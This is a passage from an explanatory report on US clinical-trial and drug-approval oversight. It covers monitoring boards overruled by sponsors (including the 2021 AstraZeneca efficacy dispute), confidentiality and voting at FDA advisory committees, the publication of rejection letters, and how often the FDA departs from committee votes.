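A sponsor that rejects a board's advice must still investigate if that advice rests on a higher rate of serious and unexpected harm. If the sponsor finds a reasonable possibility that the drug is responsible, FDA regulations require it to send the finding and the evidence to the agency and inform the trial's investigators within 15 days, or within 7 if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. If it concludes that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, it must end the trial within five working days.

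The weakness of these rules is that the sponsor judges whether the drug caused the harm, and a sponsor that has just rejected its board's advice may well decide that it didn't. The FDA's draft recommends that sponsors tell the agency about every safety recommendation from a board, whether or not the harm was serious. If the law required this, the FDA would at least know when to ask questions.

### What a board can do after a refusal

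The board can first ask to meet the sponsor's senior managers, though few charters set out a procedure for disputes. It can also try to reach someone with the power to act. Of the thirteen charters that Eckstein and colleagues studied, one allowed the board to report to the research ethics committee if necessary, four required that ethics committees be told about the board's recommendations, and two, both from commercial trials, provided for regulators to be told.

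Members can also resign. If a whole board resigned together, doctors in the trial would probably guess that something was wrong, but the patients would lose their monitors and the sponsor could appoint a more agreeable board.

Going public is riskier still, because it would usually break the members' confidentiality agreements and could expose them to a lawsuit. It could also ruin the trial by revealing the results, which would be a serious loss if the board turned out to be wrong.

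Telling the FDA privately seems much better than either, because the agency can stop the trial and is used to keeping companies' data secret. A charter could let the chair send the agency the board's recommendation and closed report if the sponsor has not acted on a safety recommendation within, say, 14 days. Sponsors might object that boards would use this as a threat, but a sponsor with a good reason for refusing should be able to explain it to the FDA.

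### The AstraZeneca dispute of March 2021

AstraZeneca's American vaccine trial enrolled 32,449 people in the United States, Peru and Chile, and gave two-thirds of them the vaccine and the rest a placebo. AstraZeneca sponsored the trial, but the US government helped fund it, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) appointed the 11-member monitoring board. The board had no safety concerns about the vaccine, but it disagreed with the company about how to describe the results.

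AstraZeneca and the monitoring board had been at odds for weeks. The board had to ask for revised reports several times, according to a New York Times account quoted in The Week's *U.S. health officials say AstraZeneca may have skewed vaccine 'efficacy data'*. Becker's Hospital Review's *AstraZeneca misrepresented COVID-19 vaccine data, oversight panel says*, also citing the Times, reports that the board had twice asked for a more rigorous check of which participants had Covid-19.

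The board first saw data up to 17 February, which showed an efficacy of 79%, meaning that vaccinated people developed symptomatic Covid-19 at a rate 79% lower than people on placebo. The board considered this figure "unstable" because many suspected cases were still unresolved. With data up to 16 March the figure was 75%, and the board warned that it could fall to 69% once the company had examined 33 remaining cases. The Washington Post obtained the board's letter and reported these details in an article that The Nation Thailand reprinted as *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021).

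Bloomberg Businessweek, citing people familiar with the discussions, reported that on Friday 19 March the board cleared the company to carry out its interim analysis of 141 confirmed cases up to 17 February, and advised it to make sure that newer cases would not change the result much. The company looked at the newer cases and decided that their effect would be negligible.

On Sunday 21 March, company officials showed US officials the results they planned to announce. They also shared a preliminary analysis suggesting that the figure would hold up with more data.

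On Monday 22 March, AstraZeneca announced 79% efficacy in *AZD1222 US Phase III Trial Met Primary Efficacy Endpoint in Preventing COVID-19*. It described the analysis as interim but did not mention the newer, lower figure. NIH's *Investigational AstraZeneca vaccine prevents COVID-19* (2021) also publicised the results. Late that night the board wrote to the company and to two government agencies that had funded the trial. The board called the data "outdated and potentially misleading" and said the company had chosen the figures most favourable to the study.

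**Tuesday 23 March.** Shortly after midnight in Washington, one of those agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), published a statement about the board's concern. AstraZeneca's head of biopharmaceuticals research learned of it at about five in the morning, when his chief executive phoned to ask what was happening. The board's letter leaked to newspapers within hours. NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, called the episode an "unforced error" by the company and said the vaccine was probably very good. AstraZeneca promised fuller results within 48 hours.

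**Wednesday 24 March.** The trial team hurried to review the additional cases, a job that normally takes weeks.

On Thursday 25 March, AstraZeneca announced 76% efficacy, based on 190 cases, in *AZD1222 US Phase III Primary Analysis Confirms Safety and Efficacy*. This time it disclosed that 14 possible cases were still unresolved and could change the figure slightly.

| Source of the figure | Efficacy |
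|---|---|
| Company announcement, 22 March | 79% |
| Board's letter, 22 March | 75%, possibly falling to 69% |
| Company announcement, 25 March | 76% (95% confidence interval 68% to 82%) |
| The trial's later journal paper | 74% |

The newest cases were less encouraging than the small change in overall efficacy suggests. An efficacy of 79% on 141 cases implies about 42 cases among vaccinated people and 99 on placebo, and 76% on 190 cases implies about 62 and 128. If the original cases stayed the same, the 49 new ones split roughly 20 to 29, which alone would give an efficacy of about 66%. Chance could explain a gap of that size in so few cases, but the gap helps explain why the board wanted the company to include them.

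The board seems to have been right about the announcement. AstraZeneca could have avoided the dispute with one sentence warning that newer data might lower the figure. But the company had some grounds for complaint, because it had used an analysis planned in advance and nobody discussed the problem with it before the letter arrived. Adrian Hill, one of the vaccine's developers at Oxford, called the board's behaviour "extraordinary" and worried about the effect on public confidence.

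The board wrote privately to the company and the funders, and NIAID, not the board, decided to publish. A board appointed by a drug company would usually have no government funder to write to. According to IFLScience, Fauci said NIAID could have been accused of a cover-up if it hadn't published. A week later he told reporters that he hadn't questioned the company's data "at all", which is hard to reconcile with his institute's statement.

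### CONVINCE and Remune

The CONVINCE trial shows that nobody can make a sponsor continue a trial. It compared a form of the blood-pressure drug verapamil with two older treatments in 16,602 patients. The sponsor, Pharmacia, ended it two years early for commercial reasons, before anyone had unblinded the results. *Principal Results of the Controlled Onset Verapamil Investigation of Cardiovascular End Points (CONVINCE) Trial* (Black et al., 2003) reported 364 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on verapamil and 365 on the older drugs.

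The hazard ratio was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.18. Verapamil could therefore have been up to 12% better or 18% worse, and the trial failed to show that the treatments were equivalent. With twice as many events and the same hazard ratio, the interval would have been about 0.92 to 1.13. An editorial in the same journal called the decision to stop the trial a broken pact with researchers and patients. A clinical hold would not have helped, because it can only stop a trial. Requiring companies to finish every trial might lead them to start fewer, but they could at least set aside enough money in advance to reach a useful answer.

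In the Remune trial, the sponsor and the investigators fought over the results after the trial ended. The trial tested Remune, a treatment made from inactivated HIV, in 2,527 patients. In 1999 the monitoring board recommended stopping because the drug showed no benefit and more time was unlikely to reveal one. The trial stopped, but Remune's maker, the Immune Response Corporation, wanted the investigators' paper to include its own, more favourable analysis of some of the patients. The investigators refused, and the company withheld part of the data. Kahn and colleagues published the negative result anyway in *Evaluation of HIV-1 Immunogen, an Immunologic Modifier* (2000), and the company sought millions of dollars in damages from their university.

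The best protection against a dispute like this is a contract, signed before the trial begins, that gives the investigators a complete copy of the data and the right to publish without the sponsor's approval. A board's advice on stopping the trial would not have prevented the dispute.

### How often sponsors refuse advice

Refusals are hard to count because boards give their advice in private and members usually promise not to discuss it. Commenting on the AstraZeneca dispute, David DeMets, who had served on monitoring boards for nearly half a century, told the Washington Post that sponsors and investigators rarely present results in a way that contradicts the board's interpretation. Stephen Evans, a professor at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, said such disagreements happen but usually stay private.

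Both men were talking about how sponsors interpret results. Refusing to stop a dangerous trial is a different problem, and no sponsor did that in the three disputes described here. This is mildly reassuring, but a sponsor that quietly ignored a warning would be much less likely to make the news than one that issued a misleading press release.

Sponsors probably seldom reject a board's safety recommendations outright. If more patients were harmed after a refusal, their lawyers could demand the board's letter and use it to show that the sponsor had been warned. The FDA can ask for the board's minutes after the trial, when the sponsor most needs the agency's trust. Doctors who learned of the refusal might also stop enrolling patients.

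These pressures are weaker when the advice isn't about safety. A company that continues a futile trial mostly wastes its own money and its patients' time, and one that ends a promising trial early may never have to explain what the results would have shown. The pressures may also be weaker for a small company with a single drug, since stopping the trial could put it out of business.

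## Running a public advisory hearing on confidential evidence

A monitoring board debates confidential results in private, but an FDA advisory committee has to debate in front of reporters, investors and competitors, even though the law forbids the agency to reveal some of what the company has told it. The FDA therefore has to decide before the meeting what the public will see.

### Before the meeting

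A 2007 law requires the FDA to refer any drug with a new active ingredient to an advisory committee before approving it, or to explain in its decision letter why it didn't. The agency increasingly chooses to explain rather than refer. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, 55% of the drugs the FDA approved in 2010 went to a committee, compared with 6% in 2021.

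Suppose the FDA decides to hold a meeting on the heart tablet. At least 15 days before the meeting, it publishes a notice in the Federal Register that gives the time, place and topic, explains how to ask to speak, and states whether any part will be closed. The company and the agency each prepare a briefing document setting out their view of the evidence. In its guidance on voting, the FDA (2008) recommends that members receive the agency's questions with these documents so that they can study them before the meeting.

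The FDA normally posts the documents at least two business days before the meeting. An independent statistician would have very little time to check the company's analysis of strokes.

The two documents can differ sharply. In July 2026 an FDA committee considered a melanoma drug from Replimune and a cell therapy from Capricor for a muscle-wasting disease. FDA reviewers wrote that Replimune's main trial was "not interpretable", according to BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA's bid to renew trust*. BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA's return to reliability* reports that Capricor and the FDA disagreed about which statistical plan the committee should use and even which outcome mattered most. Capricor's chief executive said she had thought the agency supported her company's plan. Members had to sort this out during the meeting. A short joint statement of what the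 two sides agreed on and disputed would probably have helped them.

### What the FDA has to keep secret

An FDA regulation, 21 CFR 20.61, protects two kinds of business information. A trade secret is a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make its product and that took innovation or substantial effort to develop. Confidential commercial information is a wider category that covers valuable business information of a type companies customarily hold in strict confidence.

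| Information in the heart company's application | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The process for making the tablet | Withheld as a trade secret |
| Sales forecasts and terms with suppliers | Withheld as confidential commercial information |
| Strokes and deaths in each treatment group | Confidential before approval, but the FDA may release a summary for a public hearing |
| Records that identify patients | Withheld to protect privacy |

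Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information when someone requests government records. Courts used to ask whether releasing information that a company had to submit would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same, but it did not decide whether the promise is essential.

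The ruling makes secrecy easier to defend, because a company can show how it treats its data more easily than it can prove future harm. (A 2016 law also tells agencies to release exempt records unless they foresee harm from doing so, but courts have disagreed about how this applies to business information.)

Exemption 4 only permits the FDA to withhold a company's confidential information, but the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal it without legal authority. The Act also covers committee members who are special government employees. Offenders can go to prison for up to a year and lose their jobs.

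The FDA can hold a public hearing on a pending application because its regulations allow the commissioner to disclose a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data when the public needs it to consider a specific issue. The regulations give an open committee meeting as an example. Before posting the briefing documents, the agency removes anything still protected. Many companies avoid redaction by leaving protected information out of their documents.

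If members need to hear confidential information, the FDA can close part of the meeting. Suppose some batches of the heart tablet had dissolved too quickly because of how the company made them. The agency could discuss this with members in private and then reopen the meeting to discuss the strokes. The grounds for closure in 21 CFR Part 14 include trade secrets, confidential commercial information, personal privacy, investigative files, and draft regulations whose early release would hamper the agency. The commissioner has to justify the closure in writing and can't close an entire meeting.

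### What one briefing document revealed

On 8 December 2020, two days before its vaccine committee met, the FDA posted its briefing document on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine. Anyone could read that 8 vaccinated participants and 162 on placebo had developed Covid-19, an efficacy of 95%. The document also reported four cases of Bell's palsy, a usually temporary paralysis of the face, all in the vaccine group. It listed questions the trial had not yet answered, such as how long protection would last.

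Details of the manufacturing process and batch tests stayed private, so competitors couldn't learn from the document how to make the vaccine. The FDA also blacked out many such details in the reviews it published after licensing the vaccine in 2021. The public got summary tables but not individual participants' records, so outsiders could check the agency's reasoning but couldn't rerun its analysis.

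This seems a reasonable compromise because the results of a vaccine trial are easy to separate from the details of how the vaccine is made. Knowing how many people a vaccine protected doesn't help a rival copy it.

### Presentations and public testimony

After the company and the FDA have presented their cases and answered the committee's questions, members of the public speak during the open public hearing. The FDA normally sets aside at least an hour for this. If too many people apply to speak, the agency may hold a lottery.

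Most public speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings want the agency to approve the drug under review. Leah Rand and colleagues studied 161 meetings between 2015 and 2023 at which committees voted on new drugs or new uses, and found public speakers at 155 of them, according to HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval* (2025). Speakers who had taken the drug, their relatives and people with conflicts of interest were especially likely to support it. Of 1,481 testimonies, 43% came from speakers who disclosed a conflict. The true share could be higher because the FDA encourages speakers to disclose conflicts but doesn't require it, as PharmaVoice notes. More than a third of the reported conflicts involved travel and lodging, which patients may need to attend.

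Earlier studies of single committees found much the same. The Hospitalist's *FDA can improve disclosure process* reports that 76 of 112 speakers at meetings on pain drugs supported approval. Those with a financial tie were more than eight times as likely to do so, counting ties of uncertain date. *Surprising Conflicts of Advisory Committee Speakers* describes a study of all 49 meetings of the cancer drugs committee from 2009 to 2014. More than 90% of the 103 speakers who were cancer patients supported the drug, and about 30% reported ties to its maker. Only six speakers were negative, and none of them reported ties. The study's senior author, Vinay Prasad, who later ran the FDA's biologics centre, complained in Pharmacy Times' *Financial ties may motivate some advocates for cancer drug approvals* that companies had "hijacked that microphone".

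These figures don't show that testimony changes votes, because even if committees tended to vote for the drugs that speakers praised, the drugs might simply have been good. Members can resist an appeal. In July 2026 Mindy Leffler, a consultant, told the committee considering Capricor's therapy that her son's heart function had been declining before he received it in a trial and was stable five years later. The committee voted 9–3 against the therapy. A better test of testimony's effect would be to ask members privately, before and after the hearing, how they intend to vote.

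Testimony can still mislead, because the speakers are not a representative sample of patients. Patients killed by a drug can't attend, and those it didn't help have less reason to. Preventive drugs are even harder to judge from personal stories. In the heart trial, 50 fewer people died on the tablet than on placebo, but no survivor can know whether the tablet saved his life. The 60 people who had strokes on the tablet know they had one, but about half would probably have had a stroke anyway.

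Patients can tell a committee things that a trial may not measure, such as which side effects they would accept for a longer life. Matthew McCoy, who led the study of pain drug meetings, acknowledges in Medscape's *Are FDA Panel Votes on Psych Drugs Tainted by Public Speakers' COIs?* (2020) that public comments can add perspectives the committee lacks. He and his colleagues want the FDA to require speakers to disclose conflicts of interest. This would take little effort and wouldn't stop anyone from speaking.

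### How the question affects the vote

After the public hearing, members discuss the FDA's questions and then vote on some of them. The 2008 guidance recommends that the chair hear from every member, including those who can't vote, before any vote begins. It also says questions should not be leading, should have few qualifiers and avoid double negatives. Members can ask what a question means before the vote but not during it.

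A vote can mislead even when the question is clear and neutral. In December 2020 the FDA asked its vaccine committee whether the benefits of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine outweighed its risks for people aged 16 and older. The committee voted 17–4 in favor, with one abstention. Some members were uneasy because the trial had included few people aged 16 or 17, and they could not vote to support the vaccine for adults only. Someone who saw only the vote might have thought that four experts doubted the vaccine itself.

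The heart committee's vote could depend just as much on which question the FDA asks. All 11 members might agree that the tablet reduces deaths. Eight say yes and three say no when asked whether its benefits outweigh its risks for heart attack survivors in general. Most might have said no if the FDA had asked specifically about survivors who had already had a stroke.

The chair can propose a question that the FDA didn't ask, but should first consult the agency's officials at the meeting. They consider whether the question fits the announced topic and whether it could raise conflicts of interest that the agency hadn't screened for. These checks are sensible, since a question about a rival's drug could create a conflict for a member the agency had already cleared. The agency could record in the minutes each question it turned down and why, to show that it wasn't using the checks to avoid awkward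 questions.

### Why members now vote at the same time

Committee members used to vote aloud, one after another. In November 2007 the FDA proposed simultaneous voting so that members wouldn't influence each other (The Tan Sheet, *FDA advisory committee changes*, 2007), and it finalized the recommendation in 2008. The guidance cites economic research on momentum, in which people abandon their own judgement to follow earlier voters. It adds that an audience with strong feelings about the drug could make this worse.

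Voting in turn can make a committee's majority less reliable. Suppose each of 11 members, working alone, would judge a drug correctly 70% of the time. If they all vote at once, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If they vote in turn, and everyone joins the leading side once it is two votes ahead, the majority is right only about 84% of the time. The vote is also unanimous 58% of the time, compared with 2% when they vote at once, even though only the first two members in those unanimous votes used their own judgement. Real experts are surely less easily led, but a unanimous vote is still weaker evidence when members vote in turn.

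Members can now raise their hands, hold up cards, write down their votes or press a button. At a December 2007 meeting on a heart drug, members had electronic voting devices beside their microphones, though Pink Sheet's *Stand Up and Be Counted* noted that not every committee seemed to know about the change. Because the guidance isn't binding, a committee could still vote in turn. The Federation of American Scientists' *Advisory Committees for the 21st Century Recommendations Toolkit* (2024) recommends that the FDA eliminate voting in turn.

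Shortly after the ballot, someone reads out each member's name and vote, because the FDA thinks the public should know which expert holds which opinion. Members can then explain their votes, and these explanations are often more useful than the count. One of the three members who voted against the heart tablet might say she would support it with a warning about strokes, while another might think the trial had missed too many deaths. A change to the label could meet the first objection, but the second might require a new trial.

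### Whether committees should vote at all

Committees typically don't vote when they discuss a trial's design or a draft guidance document. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, suggested in several interviews that votes could be useful but weren't necessary at every meeting. Other FDA officials defended votes in February 2024, arguing that they make a committee's deliberations clearer (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes*).

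Committee members overwhelmingly want to keep voting. The Federation of American Scientists found that 87% of the 30 members it interviewed gave voting the highest rating for importance. In a survey of more than 400 current and former members by 3D Communications, a firm that prepares companies for these meetings, 95% wanted to keep voting on benefits and risks. These results are weak evidence that committees should vote, because few people would choose to give up a vote they already have.

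The FDA should probably keep committee votes on whether to approve a product, because a recorded vote makes it obvious when the agency has rejected its advisers' opinion. Without a vote, officials would have much more freedom to describe a divided discussion as support for whatever they had already decided. The best argument against voting is that it reduces a day of discussion to one number, which then becomes the headline, so the FDA should probably also publish each member's explanation next to the count.

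### Publishing rejection letters

When the FDA decides not to approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. These letters used to stay private unless the company described them publicly, someone obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request, or the FDA released them after later approving the drug (DLA Piper, 2025).

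Companies' own descriptions left out 85% of the FDA's concerns about safety and efficacy, according to a 2015 FDA analysis cited in HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters*. When the FDA had asked for a new trial, companies didn't mention the request 40% of the time.

In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters into a public database. All concerned products it later approved, and most were already public, as Eglovitch (2025) noted in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*. The more important change came in September, when the agency released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future ones promptly. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA to publish in real time all Complete Response Letters* reports that staff would first remove confidential commercial information.

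When the FDA published its letter rejecting ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug from Summit Therapeutics, the public learned more than the company had announced. According to Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, Summit said on 15 November 2026 that the FDA wanted proof that the drug helped patients live longer, and noted that no approved treatment for these patients had provided such proof. The letter, published two days later, showed that the agency would also accept a new trial in which the drug delayed tumour growth or improved another outcome that mattered to patients. BioSpace's *Summit's rejection letter reveals FDA's deeper concerns about trial design, safety* adds that 93% of the events behind the drug's main result came from patients enrolled in China. The FDA had warned Summit about this in 2023 and again in 2025.

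Investors have welcomed the policy, but some drug companies want the FDA to stop publishing rejection letters or at least consult them first. In April 2026, an unnamed company filed a petition calling the releases unlawful and asking the agency to give companies notice and 10 days to object before publishing a letter, as BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA's trove of rejection letters* reports. The petition said that one published letter had given competitors "a roadmap" to approval and that some companies had never announced their applications.

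That last complaint has the strongest legal basis. FDA regulations treat even the existence of an unannounced application as confidential, and Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said publishing certain letters is "just not legal" (BioSpace, *FDA's radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*). The agency has asked Congress for explicit authority and planned to propose a rule in October 2026 to widen the commissioner's discretion. The advocacy group CSPI (2026), which also wants the letters published, thinks none of its 32 proposals for a more open FDA clearly requires a new law, but says new laws would help with half of them.

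Giving companies a short time to check redactions seems fair, because the FDA can't take back a secret after publishing it. But during those 10 days investors would have only the company's account of the rejection. The agency could avoid this by immediately publishing a brief summary of its reasons whenever the application was already public.

Published letters can't replace a hearing because they give only the FDA's side and appear after the decision, when outside experts can no longer influence it. Redactions and the privacy of the agency's meetings with companies also leave gaps, as BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* notes. But a letter costs the agency far less than a hearing, and it can explain the rejection of a drug that no committee discussed.

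The FDA has applied the policy erratically. It stopped publishing letters in April 2026 after receiving the petition, then posted 14 on 10 July (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*). On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that releases seemed to have stopped again, but the Summit letter appeared five days later. By 2 December the FDA had also published its latest letter to Capricor. Marty Makary, the commissioner who began the policy, left in May, and the agency changed its acting commissioner again at the start of December (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). Each new commissioner can end publication unless a rule or a law requires it.

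## How often the FDA overrules its advisory committees

The FDA usually does what its advisory committees recommend, but it is hard to tell how often their advice is the reason. Researchers who compared hundreds of votes with the agency's later decisions reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether it more often overrules yes votes or no votes. The agency can also avoid a disagreement by not calling a committee meeting.

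### Refusals after a yes and approvals after a no

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared 376 committee votes on drugs and medical devices from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA had done a year later. The FDA went against 83 of the votes, or 22%. In 62 of those cases it was more restrictive than the committee, usually because it refused a product the committee had supported. In the other 21 it was less restrictive.

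The FDA was more restrictive than its committees in 62 cases and less restrictive in 21, mostly because committees vote yes far more often than no. According to MedCity News, the agency was more restrictive after 23% of favourable votes and less restrictive after 19% of unfavourable ones, a gap that chance could easily explain. Those percentages imply about 265 favourable votes and 111 unfavourable ones. If the FDA had overruled both kinds at the same rate, about 70% of the disagreements would still have been on the restrictive side.

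The totals also combine votes on approving products with votes on safety actions, such as adding a warning to the label or withdrawing a drug. The FDA departed from 13 of the 27 safety votes, and in 12 of those cases it had not taken the recommended action within a year, according to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019). Excluding the safety votes, the FDA refused approval after 61 favourable votes (roughly 24%) and granted it after 9 unfavourable votes (roughly 10%).

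The FDA thus seems slower than its advisers both to approve products and to act against those already on sale. Audrey Zhang suggested to BioWorld (2019) that the agency may avoid new actions of any kind to protect its credibility. The FDA was also less likely to overrule a committee whose members largely agreed. Zhang and her colleagues found no link between the FDA's disagreements with its committees and public speakers' statements, members' conflicts of interest or press coverage.

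### Why a later study seems to find the opposite

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined drug committee votes from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA had followed 262 of 298, or 88%. Among the new drugs put to a vote, the FDA had approved 20 that a committee had voted against and had not approved 5 that a committee had supported.

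A third study, by the consultancy 3D Communications, covered 133 meetings on drugs, biologics and devices from 2017 to 2022 and found 86% agreement, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*. The table leaves out votes on safety actions, and its first three rows cover only initial approvals.

| Votes | When the researchers checked | Refused or not yet approved after a yes | Approved after a no |
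|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and devices, 2008–2015 (271 votes) | After one year | 48 | 8 |
| Drugs, 2010–2021 (215 votes) | After one year | 22 | 8 |
| Drugs, 2010–2021 (207 votes) | November 2022 | 5 | 20 |
| Drugs, biologics and devices, 2017–2022 (133 votes) | At the FDA's first decision | 12 | 6 |

Most of the conflict between the studies disappears when they count FDA decisions at the same point in time. After one year, Daval and colleagues also found more refusals after a yes vote than approvals after a no vote. A company can gather more evidence and reapply after a refusal, but the FDA seldom reverses an approval, so researchers who wait longer will find fewer refusals and more approvals. The FDA later approved 29 of the 48 products in the first row.

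The choice of products and years also affects the measured rate. Zhang's group included devices, and almost half the cases in which it found the FDA stricter than its advisers came from 2008 and 2009, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*. Daval's group started with 2010, so it excluded those two years.

In a commentary on the Daval study, Genevieve Kanter argued that the FDA "appears to have been looking for reasons to approve drugs" (quoted in Craven, 2023, *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*). At one year, the FDA had departed from 15% of favourable votes and 12% of unfavourable ones, which gives her claim little support. Among drugs the agency eventually approved, the median time to approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. A company can complete a new trial in 700 days, and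 an approval based on that trial doesn't necessarily overrule the committee.

The one-year count is probably the better measure of whether the FDA listens to its advisers. It still misses quick approvals based on new evidence and counts short delays as refusals.

### Why agreement does not prove influence

An advisory committee and the FDA can agree often without either influencing the other, because both judge the same evidence. In the one-year figures from Daval's group, committees supported 69% of the new drugs and the FDA approved 63%, so unrelated votes and decisions would have matched about 55% of the time. If the committee and the agency each independently reached the right answer 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of drugs.

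The FDA also has several ways to shape a vote. It decides which drugs go to a committee, and if it refers mainly drugs it expects the members to like, agreement will be high. It writes both the briefing document that members read beforehand and the questions they vote on. Daval and colleagues found that the wording of questions about approval varied substantially. In some cases the FDA asked whether approval should "be delayed" until a trial had finished, and a member who thought the drug probably worked could still vote for the delay.

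Cases where the agency's view was public before the vote are more informative. FDA reviewers had criticized Replimune's main trial, but the committee voted 10–3 in favor of the company's melanoma drug in July 2026, BioSpace reported. About a week later, the FDA granted the drug accelerated approval after rejecting it twice, according to *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug* (Gardner, 2026).

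The committee may well have changed the outcome. But the FDA's new leaders had already reversed several of their predecessors' decisions, so they might have approved the drug anyway. The agency could make a committee's influence easier to measure by having its reviewers record a provisional decision before each meeting and publishing it afterwards.

### Three approvals that went against the vote

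Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, reports that Daval's group had earlier counted ten new drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2021 after a negative vote. The later count of 20 is higher apparently because it includes new versions of old drugs, such as hydrocodone. Three of the ten caused particular controversy.

Eteplirsen is Sarepta's treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys muscle. In 2016 an FDA advisory committee voted 7–3 against full approval, with three abstentions, and 8–5 against accelerated approval. According to BioWorld, one member said he had voted no on the second question by mistake; a yes from him would have made the vote 7–6 against. The FDA granted accelerated approval that September, after a public outcry and a long internal argument. Its stated reason was that the drug slightly raised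 levels of dystrophin, a muscle protein these patients lack, and that the increase was reasonably likely to help them.

Ten years later, the best new evidence is indirect. Two related Sarepta drugs, Amondys 45 and Vyondys 53, failed the trials meant to confirm their benefit, according to BioSpace's *Capricor and Replimune prep for FDA adcomms, Q2 earnings roll on*. Both use the same approach as eteplirsen in patients with different mutations. Their failure makes the committee's doubts seem more justified, but it can't show that eteplirsen doesn't work.

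Selinexor treats multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. In 2019 the committee voted 8–5 to wait for a larger trial's results, partly because of the drug's side effects. Vinay Prasad, then an academic critic of the FDA, put the rate of fatal side effects attributed to the drug at 8.9%. The FDA granted accelerated approval anyway. MedCity News reports that the agency relied on the completed trial and on confidential early results from the larger one, supplied by its monitoring board. The early results gave the agency a better reason to depart from the vote, but outsiders couldn't check them at the time.

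In the larger trial, BOSTON, adding selinexor to standard drugs was later found to delay the cancer's progression by a median of about four months, and the FDA widened the approval in December 2020. The result supports the agency's judgement that the drug worked, but it doesn't show that the committee was wrong to want to wait, since its members had asked for this trial and could not have known its result.

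The third drug is aducanumab (Aduhelm), the Alzheimer's treatment that the FDA approved in June 2021 despite the committee's near-unanimous opposition. The agency concluded that the drug was reasonably likely to slow the disease because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain. Officials had told the committee that they weren't considering accelerated approval, so members never discussed whether clearing plaques was good enough evidence. Pink Sheet reported that the officials later told congressional investigators they had used data from several drug programmes that wasn't available when the committee met.

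Aaron Kesselheim, one of the three members who resigned, co-wrote both Daval studies, which is relevant to their criticism of the agency. In January 2024 the drug's maker, Biogen, announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so that trial will not show whether the committee was right.

In all three cases the FDA accepted more uncertainty than the committee wanted, to give patients earlier access to treatment. That choice is easier to defend if the company has to finish a confirming trial by a fixed date. Patients got aducanumab early, but the confirming trial that was supposed to follow was never finished.

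### How the FDA defends departing from a vote

The FDA says it pays more attention to its advisers' reasoning than to vote totals, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA, Advisory Committees Rarely Disagree*. This is sensible because a negative vote can mean "not yet". One committee voted to defer a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab until a trial had finished. The FDA waited for the results and then approved the new use. Daval and colleagues discuss this case among the disagreements, although the agency had done what its advisers suggested.

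Committee members also have to answer on the day of the meeting, while FDA officials can take longer and ask the company for more data or another study. Zhang and colleagues think this helps explain why the FDA is often stricter than its advisers. The agency's greater ability to investigate is a good defence of a refusal, which it can reverse if the new data are reassuring. It is a weaker defence of an approval, because patients will start taking the drug before anyone has resolved the committee's doubts.

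New evidence is a better reason to approve a drug after its committee has voted against it, but the FDA rarely takes that evidence back to the committee. Between 2010 and 2021, only eight drug meetings repeated an earlier vote. At six of them the committee changed its recommendation from no to yes, and the FDA approved all eight drugs. Companies and officials may have brought back only drugs whose prospects had clearly improved, but the results still suggest that members will change their votes when the evidence changes.

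The FDA seldom explains in detail why it rejected a committee's advice. It did so for aducanumab, publishing a response to the members' objections as part of its review. Craven reports that Daval and his co-authors recommend this as a model for other drugs. A written reply to each main objection would take little work and would help most when the agency has evidence that the committee never saw.

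In a survey by 3D Communications after the aducanumab decision, a majority of the advisory committee members surveyed said that a large enough vote against a drug should block its approval. Such a rule would probably backfire, because officials who wanted to approve a drug would have a stronger reason to avoid taking it to the committee, and they could legally do so.

### The choice not to ask

The fall in referrals began well before the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2011, 17 of the 29 new drugs the FDA approved had gone to a committee. In 2017 only 4 of 46 had, and in 2019 only 6 of 48, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How and when the FDA seeks outside advice on drug approvals* (2022). By 2021 the share was 6%. These figures cover only approved drugs, so they leave out drugs that a committee helped keep off the market. But the number of meetings also fell, from 50 in 2012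 to 18 in 2021.

Some of the decline may be harmless, because many drugs work much like earlier ones. When the FDA approved the psoriasis drug Sotyktu without a meeting, it said the application raised no significant issues that were unexpected for a drug of its class. One sentence like this appears to be enough to meet the FDA's legal duty to explain why it held no meeting. In *Where did all the FDA adcomms go?*, Joseph Daval told Endpoints News that the FDA might be avoiding meetings because it feared a negative vote on a drug it wanted to approve. Nobody can test this without knowing which drugs officials considered referring and why they decided against it.

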